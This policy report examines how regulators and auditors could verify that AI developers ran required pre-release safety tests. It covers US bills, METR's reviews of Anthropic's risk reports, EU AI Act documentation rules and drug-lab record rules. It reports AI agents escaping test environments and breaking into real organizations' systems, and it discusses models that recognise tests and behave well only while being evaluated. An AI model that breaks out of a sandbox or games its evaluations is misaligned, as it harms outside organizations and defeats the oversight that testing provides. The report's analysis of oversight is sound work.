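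It is also uncertain whether enough qualified firms exist. The sponsors seem to have expected a shortage, because very large developers would get at least a year to hire an IVO after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

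Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a competing bill in November that would send models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, and could take 30 more. Developers would also have to hand over information about their own safety tests. The government would hold a dated file on each model it reviewed, which would make it easy to catch a developer that released a model without submitting it. The file would be less useful if the agency fell behind, because the bill lets a developer release a model when the government misses its deadline.

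Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These proposals may not become law soon. None of the three speakers on Keith's panel predicted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

A state could revive the test-record clause from SB 1047. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably have prevented this, because it barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency and third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that under Trahan's November outline, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. California could then require developers to keep the actual test results, which federal auditors could inspect.

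## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has invited outside reviewers since 2025. Its main reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has published reviews of several of them. Anthropic and METR negotiated what METR could see and publish.

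An outsider who reviews a safety test can attest to three different facts:

- The developer ran the test.
- The developer ran it as described, on the stated model and under the stated conditions.
- The result supports the developer's conclusion.

A regulator mostly needs the first two to enforce a pre-deployment testing requirement. METR's reviews mostly address the last, which takes more expertise. A reviewer can find serious faults in a developer's reasoning without checking whether a particular test was run before a particular release.

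### The October review of misalignment risk

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It supported this with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had failed to notice, and that its safeguards would probably contain several other kinds of misalignment.

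METR assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement with Anthropic therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models.

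The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers did not have the test records behind the report, so they would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had misdescribed a test or left out a failed one.

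Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. They disclosed all this at the top of the review. Such a disclosure cannot reveal a veto, because a vetoed review would not be published.

### The November assessment of AI research

METR had much more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If AI greatly accelerates that research, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly. METR worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also saw data on computing power and staff numbers, and test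 scores for unreleased models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

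The main evidence was a capability index that Anthropic had adapted from the research group Epoch AI's. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

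Readers can see these figures but not most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on redacted material. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

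Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what the assessment revealed.

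The extra access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR had read both the public and private versions of the report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

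| Fact to attest | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ran the tests | METR relied on Anthropic's report | METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied |
| Anthropic ran them as described | METR relied on Anthropic's report | METR analysed the scores and interviewed staff, a partial check |
| The results support the conclusion | METR's main subject | METR's main subject |

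### Records that the company selects

METR depended on Anthropic to find and hand over the right records, and even a cooperative company can miss some. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anyone who checked only the instructions would have concluded that the tests were isolated.

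Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30 after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did in each test. It used an AI agent to speed up the search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic's staff found those transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, and the transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January.

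The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

METR's request was therefore useful even before METR read any transcripts, because it made Anthropic search its files again. But if Anthropic had handed over the transcripts from its first search, METR would have received an incomplete set and might never have known. An auditor can reduce this risk by making its own list of tests. For example, it could take the record of all jobs run on the company's test computers and ask for each job's transcript. The auditor would then notice any missing transcript, unless someone had also removed that job from the record.

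In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reported that the company supplied existing internal materials, written answers and interviews. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Real tests that prove little

Even a complete and honest record can be weak evidence of safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. An auditor could have confirmed that all 16 answered and that Anthropic counted their answers correctly. But METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate to establish Anthropic's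 conclusion, even though it agreed with that conclusion.

METR was similarly cautious about informal polls in the November assessment. In polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

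A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every question would get an excellent score but fail to direct someone in crisis to help. An accurate log of those refusals could therefore make an unhelpful model look safe.

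The problem is worse if a model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave well during tests and differently once customers are using it, so an accurate test log would record only the good behaviour.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 tasks that it could sabotage, and it sabotages none. If the model behaves the same way in real use, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it sabotages fewer than about 0.3 percent of such tasks, because at a higher rate the test would probably have caught at least one case. Now suppose the model recognised 900 of the tasks as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 100 are evidence of its behaviour in real use, so the developer can rule out only rates above about 3 percent. If the model recognised all 1,000, the test provides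 no such limit. The log of results would look the same in all three cases, so the developer could not tell them apart without knowing which tasks the model had recognised.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than Anthropic believed. One partial remedy is to watch how a model behaves with real users. METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, after the public had been using the model for weeks, and said it would have been less confident without that experience. A developer cannot have this evidence when it decides whether to make a model public.

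A certificate that a developer "passed" its safety tests could therefore mislead readers unless the auditor states separately whether the tests took place and how much they prove. An auditor with the right records can establish with near certainty that the tests took place, but how much they prove is a scientific judgment on which competent reviewers may disagree, as METR's own team did in November.

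### Internal auditors

A company can also employ its own auditors. Internal auditors report to the board of directors, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides their work into three levels:

- Model-level audits check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves.
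- System-level audits check the surrounding controls, such as logging, access and monitoring.
- Governance-level audits check who approves a release, on what information, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

Governance-level audits are the cheapest because they rely mainly on interviews and documents. They could find missing approvals like those at OpenAI, but they can miss what engineers actually do. The paper's example is the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched, which attackers exploited in 2017. An AI developer could likewise have a signed release approval on file for a model that nobody had tested. To rule that out, an auditor would also need system-level evidence, such as a log showing that the test ran.

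The paper asks for much more evidence than METR had in October, such as raw red-teaming logs and a cryptographic check of the model version. In accounting terms, such evidence helps an auditor give "reasonable assurance", a positive opinion that a statement is correct. An auditor who does less work can give "limited assurance", which means only that the auditor found no sign of an error. A review based on the company's own report could give at most limited assurance that the tests took place.

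The paper puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would have to cover about three releases. It suggests adding unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. A board that learned of a release without the required safety approval, as with GPT-4 Turbo, could use such a review to investigate and have findings within two months.

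Internal auditors can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may feel that the company is reviewing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may lack inside knowledge or hope to sell the company other services. The paper favors combining the two, with an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. It cites METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report as an example, and notes that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a list of detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence.

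### Payment and independence

According to KSL, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the statutory audits, where the developer pays the auditor. But METR discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that offended all five companies could find it hard to continue its work.

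Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to be a real check on it. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

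METR called one Anthropic report far from adequate and found that the company had publicly understated how fast its research was accelerating. This willingness to criticize is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic. The objection about METR's authority is harder to answer, because writing harsh reviews does not give METR any right to return.

Anthropic changed its terms in October, a month after Gyges wrote. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information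 or model architecture.

Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

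In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release. That may well be right, since a model can do harm inside the company before its release. But periodic assessments are not designed to catch a skipped pre-release test, and they might not establish whether the developer finished a particular test before a particular launch.

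The embedded team could do both. Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that the role of such evaluators includes verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments. When a promised test finished, a METR employee could write down the date, model version and result, and METR could keep the note outside the company, where Anthropic could not quietly alter it. Anthropic could still refuse to let METR keep such notes, or end the arrangement before the next release, since no law requires it to host evaluators.

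## Test documentation under the EU AI Act

Anthropic can end METR's access when it chooses, but an AI company that refuses to give the European Commission its test records risks a fine. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), certain AI systems must keep a log while customers use them (Article 12) and must have a file of test reports before they go on sale (Annex IV).

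The act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A high-risk system either serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, or is part of a product covered by safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. General-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT-6, can do many tasks. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.

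### The usage log and the test file

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the log is meant to help spot dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and help the organization using the system monitor how it works. For software that identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, the log must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. None of these entries shows that anyone tested the system before it went on sale.

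Evidence of testing belongs in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the provider must describe its testing procedures, data and metrics, and include "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". *Article 11*, an online compliance guide, explains that the provider must prepare this documentation before putting the system on the market. A provider with no signed test report would therefore break the documentation rule even if it had tested the system, much as it would under the test-record clause in California's SB 1047.

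The file covers most of the five facts that an enforcer has to prove. The test logs show that someone ran a test, the description of procedures shows the method, and an inspector can compare the date on a report with the date of sale. The provider must state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, but Annex IV does not expressly require each report to name the version tested. It also does not require a record that the people who approved the release had read the results.

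The word "all" makes Annex IV broader than SB 1047, which covered only tests "used in the assessment". But a provider that disliked a result could avoid writing a report about it. The result would then appear only in the test logs, and only if the provider included the log of that run.

An Article 12 log can still help show the order of events. If its first entries record customers using the system in March, and the only signed test report is from April, the inspector has good evidence that the provider tested too late.

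### How long the provider keeps each record

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* states that the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It also covers quality management documents, decisions by outside certifiers and the provider's declaration that the system complies. It does not mention Article 12 logs.

Article 19 requires those logs to be kept for at least six months. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software manual, gives this figure but adds that high-risk systems need ten years. Since Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems, the manual seems to have confused the rule for logs with the rule for test reports. A company that followed it would keep its usage logs longer than necessary. The opposite mistake, deleting test reports after six months, would break the law.

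The provider must also keep the documentation up to date. The *Article 11* guide calls it a "living record" that changes when the provider retrains the model on new data or materially alters its design. This makes it harder for an investigator to see the file as it stood on the day of release. Article 18 does not explicitly require the provider to keep every superseded version, although Annex IV requires a description of the changes made over the system's lifetime. A provider can avoid the problem by adding new test reports without removing the old ones.

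### Who checks the file

Most providers of Annex III systems will check their own files. Independent certifiers, called notified bodies, review some systems before sale, but the only Annex III systems they can currently review are biometric ones, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act. Products under Annex I follow the procedures in their own safety laws, and some manufacturers can certify their own products if they apply official standards.

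A company that sells hiring software would therefore declare its own compliance, and a national authority would see the test reports only if it asked for them. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent audit of hiring tools but few records. An investigator who read the European file would learn much more from it than from New York's records.

The EU also partly solves New York's problem of finding out who is bound by the law. If a system serves a purpose listed in Annex III but its provider thinks it poses no significant risk, the provider must write down that assessment before sale, give it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. This is close to the signed explanation suggested earlier for New York employers, although a provider that ignores the law altogether would not appear in the database.

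The 2026 amendments put the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on GPT-6, for example, the AI Office would supervise it. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order the company to keep documents, which could stop it from deleting test results once an investigation begins.

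These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems in Annex I products, so nobody yet knows how well the test file works in practice.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that puts a system on the market before the deadline needs to comply only if it later changes the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A vendor could launch a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without an Annex IV file. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. Their files' value as proof of testing will depend partly on whether the form still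 requires signed test reports.

### Records for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models began earlier, on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

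Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. These providers must evaluate the model, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Unlike SB 53, Article 55 requires testing regardless of what the developer has promised.

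Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how long before release to finish them. Much of that detail comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that providers may use to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

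A company that signs the code must also confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. The AI Office should therefore know which of the company's rules applied on release day. California might have to establish this from internal records.

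The code does not require a company to repeat any part of an earlier risk assessment that is "still appropriate". This avoids pointless work when a model has barely changed, but a company might then release one version based on a test of another, and people could dispute whether that test still applied. An investigator would need to see the earlier test and the company's reasons for thinking that the result still held.

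### The model report and outside evaluators

Before release, a company that has signed the code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced the model's risks. This requirement resembles the deposit scheme in the earlier example about fines, because a missing report is easy to notice.

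The code lets a company acting in good faith send an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to explain why the company decided to go ahead with the release, but it can leave out the details of the tests. For about three weeks, the AI Office might have the company's conclusion without the evidence, and a dishonest company could use that time to run a test it had skipped. The full report would need to include the date of each test to rule this out.

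Companies must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for ten years after release, and show them to the AI Office if asked. The safety chapter explains that companies should record serious incidents as they go because relevant information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns that something went wrong. The same can happen to test results, which may be spread across several teams and contractors.

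The code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well. An evaluator who tested a named version before release could attest to that directly, which METR could not do in its October review of Anthropic's report. But the company may go without outside evaluators if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could apply often if qualified evaluators are as scarce as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to expect.

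| | Article 12 log | Annex IV file | Model report and supporting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk systems in use | Design and testing of high-risk systems | Risk assessment of models with systemic risk |
| When the company makes it | During use | Before sale | Before release, with up to 15 business days' delay for the full report |
| Minimum retention | Six months | Ten years after sale begins | Ten years after release |
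| How a regulator gets it | On request | On request | The company sends the report and supplies other records on request |
| Evidence of pre-release tests | Almost none | Test logs and signed, dated reports | Descriptions of evaluations and their results |

Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, so the Commission could still find that a company with a complete set of reports had tested its model badly.

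### The Commission's power to demand records

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a provider to fix, restrict or withdraw one. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

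0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The same maximum fine applies to breaking the act's rules, refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for documents, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

A developer that skipped a test cannot lower the maximum fine by refusing to answer. If it invents a test report, it gives the Commission another reason to fine it. If it admits that it has no records, it has answered completely but has also admitted to breaking the duty to document its tests.

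Incomplete answers are harder to punish than refusals, because the Commission has to know that something is missing. If a company gave an answer as incomplete as the one California says it got from OpenAI, the Commission could fine the company for the answer alone. The company could challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot learn which tests they ran.

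The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. But the power to demand documents matters more for detecting a skipped test, because a later evaluation cannot show whether the company ran the required test.

In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings if it finds apparent evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

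### Five years to impose a fine

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. A company that released a model without testing it might argue that the breach was complete on release day, as the utility did in the American power plant case. The Commission could reply that the duty to evaluate a model under Article 55 continues after release, so the breach lasts until the provider runs the evaluation.

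That argument may matter less in Europe because the Commission can restart the limitation period. Each request for documents begins a new five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time a case spends before the Court of Justice. If a company releases an untested model on March 1, 2027, and a court treats the breach as complete that day, the first period ends on March 1, 2032. If the Commission asks for the test records in February 2032, it has until February 2037.

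Like the US regulator in *Gabelli*, the Commission gets no extra time if it discovers a breach late, but it can get more time simply by making a request before the deadline. The code's retention period matches the ten-year limit. A signatory that follows the code should still have its descriptions of the tests in February 2037.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organizations. On October 9, 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the act's panel of scientific experts. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked the two companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Both companies have signed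 the code of practice.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent each of the two companies two requests and received the replies on November 24. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since. Some of the answers may depend on outsiders' records, since KultureGeek reports that the configuration mistake behind the Anthropic incidents occurred at Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic.

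In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). As of December 5, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and had fined neither company.

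The inquiries, like California's lawsuit, concern tests that took place. They will show how much detail the Commission can get from a frontier developer, but not how it would handle a developer that had run no tests.

### The exemption for research

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents because the models were still in testing. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The exemption is reasonable because developers need to study unfinished models, including their dangerous behavior, without first proving that they are safe to sell.

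A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the AI Act during the test phase, but that the act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the act. This interpretation is difficult to defend because "placing on the market" means making a model available for the first time, and an agent that breaks into a company's computers has not been supplied to a customer.

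Article 55 may give the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing them, as well as selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic have such models on the market. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if the agents ran on an early version of a model the company later released than if they ran on a model it abandoned.

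The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion would probably apply to a planned trial with real users, like Microsoft's test of Bing in India, if a company ran one in Europe. It fits an accidental escape less well, because the company meant the test to stay inside a simulation.

The exemption matters much less when a developer skips a pre-release test. The developer breaks the rule only by releasing the model, which puts it on the market. The Commission can then demand the documentation for all the testing behind the model, including tests run while the exemption still applied. The exemption mainly protects how a developer conducts its experiments, and models that it never sells.

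### Whether dates and signatures are enough

Requiring a signed and dated report should be enough to catch careless providers. A provider that forgot a test will have no report of it, and its managers may be unwilling to sign a false one. The signature also gives an investigator the name of someone to question. But Annex IV does not specify what kind of signature the provider must use, or require that later changes to the file be detectable.

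Suppose a vendor starts selling an untested hiring tool on January 10, 2028, and a national authority asks for the file in 2031. The vendor writes a test report that week, dates it December 20, 2027, and persuades a manager to sign it. The file then appears to contain what Annex IV requires. An investigator might notice that the report mentions a software version from 2029, or that the manager had not yet joined the company in 2027, but a careful forger would avoid both mistakes.

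*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a 2026 paper by Ghanem and Al-Bander, offers a way to grade this weakness. The paper concerns audits of AI agents, and it grades evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it:

- Grade 0 is the agent's own account of what it did.
- Grade 1 is a log that the agent cannot alter but its provider can.
- Grade 2 is a record that nobody can alter undetected after an outsider has witnessed it.
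- Grade 3 is a record made in protected conditions that also prevent anyone from inventing it in the first place.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor's independence from the company and from the AI technology under audit. The whole audit receives the lowest of the three grades. A human expert whom the Commission appoints and pays could score 3 for both kinds of independence, but an Annex IV file that the provider controls would score about 1 as evidence. The audit's grade would be

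min(3, 3, 1) = 1.

On this scale, replacing a company's own auditor with an independent one does not help if both must rely on a file the company could have rewritten. The rule is strict, given that an independent auditor may be more likely to notice a forgery, but it shows why the EU cannot make up for weak records just by appointing better inspectors.

The code of practice does little to make a company's records stronger proof of testing. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code's transparency chapter includes a measure on the quality, integrity and security of documentation. That measure is meant to protect documents from unintended changes, so it doesn't address a company that deliberately backdates a report.

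The model report is better protected because the AI Office has its own copy. A company that later rewrote its internal results would risk contradicting the copy it sent before release. But the report does not contain every test log, so the company could still change details it left out.

The Commission has stricter rules for documents that companies send during an investigation. These documents must carry a qualified electronic signature, a digital signature that makes later changes detectable, and the Commission treats a document as not received if it cannot verify the signature. But the signature reveals only changes made after the company signs, which may be years after the test. The vendor in the example could put a valid signature on its false report in 2031.

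*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out the same limit in its own proposal for signed records of AI agents' work. A valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the record is true or complete. It also cannot stop someone from deleting the record. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company with a commercial interest in such records, so they had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

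Missing tests are a separate problem from altered ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a project that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses but had to exclude 82 because the tool might have read only part of the page. A digital signature on such a record could be valid even if half the page was missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record state whether the observation finished, what larger group it came from, and what was left out and why.

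A provider could take the same approach in its Annex IV file by including a numbered list of every test run, including those that failed or stopped early. An inspector who found reports for runs 1 to 14 and 16 to 20 would know to ask about run 15. Without such a list, the requirement to include "all test reports" is hard to enforce, because only the provider knows how many there should be.

The EU could also require providers to send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the complete test file before release. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and it reveals none of the contents. A provider could still invent a report before release, but it would have to do so for every untested release, before knowing whether anyone would ask to see the file.

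## Laboratory records in drug safety testing

American drug regulators have been dealing with invented test reports since the 1970s. The rules they wrote in response require laboratory staff to write down results as they get them, and each laboratory to keep a list of all its safety studies. These requirements address two gaps in the EU's test file.

### The fabricated studies at Industrial Bio-Test

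Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. It ran an estimated 35 to 40 percent of all toxicology tests in the United States, according to ExposedbyCMD, an investigative news site.

In April 1976 Adrian Gross, an investigator at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined an IBT study of the painkiller naproxen. The results seemed unrealistic to him, so he went to the laboratory and read the raw data. He kept finding the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which turned out to mean that an animal's body was "too badly decomposed". Nobody can properly examine the organs of an animal in that state, so any detailed organ findings IBT reported for it would have to be invented.

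Other tests would have been worthless even if staff had recorded them honestly. Schneider's *Faking It* describes an animal room that staff called the "Swamp", where a faulty watering system sprayed the cages and left a pool four inches deep on the floor. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. Those deaths could not show whether the chemical under test was poisonous.

According to a widely repeated count, government auditors later examined 867 IBT studies and judged 618 of them, or 71 percent, invalid. In *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, a federal grand jury charged IBT's president, Joseph Calandra, and three colleagues, Moreno Keplinger, Paul Wright and James Plank, with making false statements, mail fraud and wire fraud. A jury convicted the three colleagues in 1983, after the judge had declared a mistrial for Calandra because he was ill.

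Gross caught IBT because its staff had kept working notes that did not match its reports. The companies that paid for the studies and the agencies that relied on them normally saw only the reports.

### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA found similar problems at other laboratories and wrote a code of practice, which became law in June 1979, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. The code, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), is Part 58 of the FDA's regulations. EPA (1983) announced similar standards for tests of pesticides and toxic chemicals.

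Part 58 covers laboratory safety studies that support an application to research or sell a product. It does not cover human trials or early experiments to find out whether a substance might be useful.

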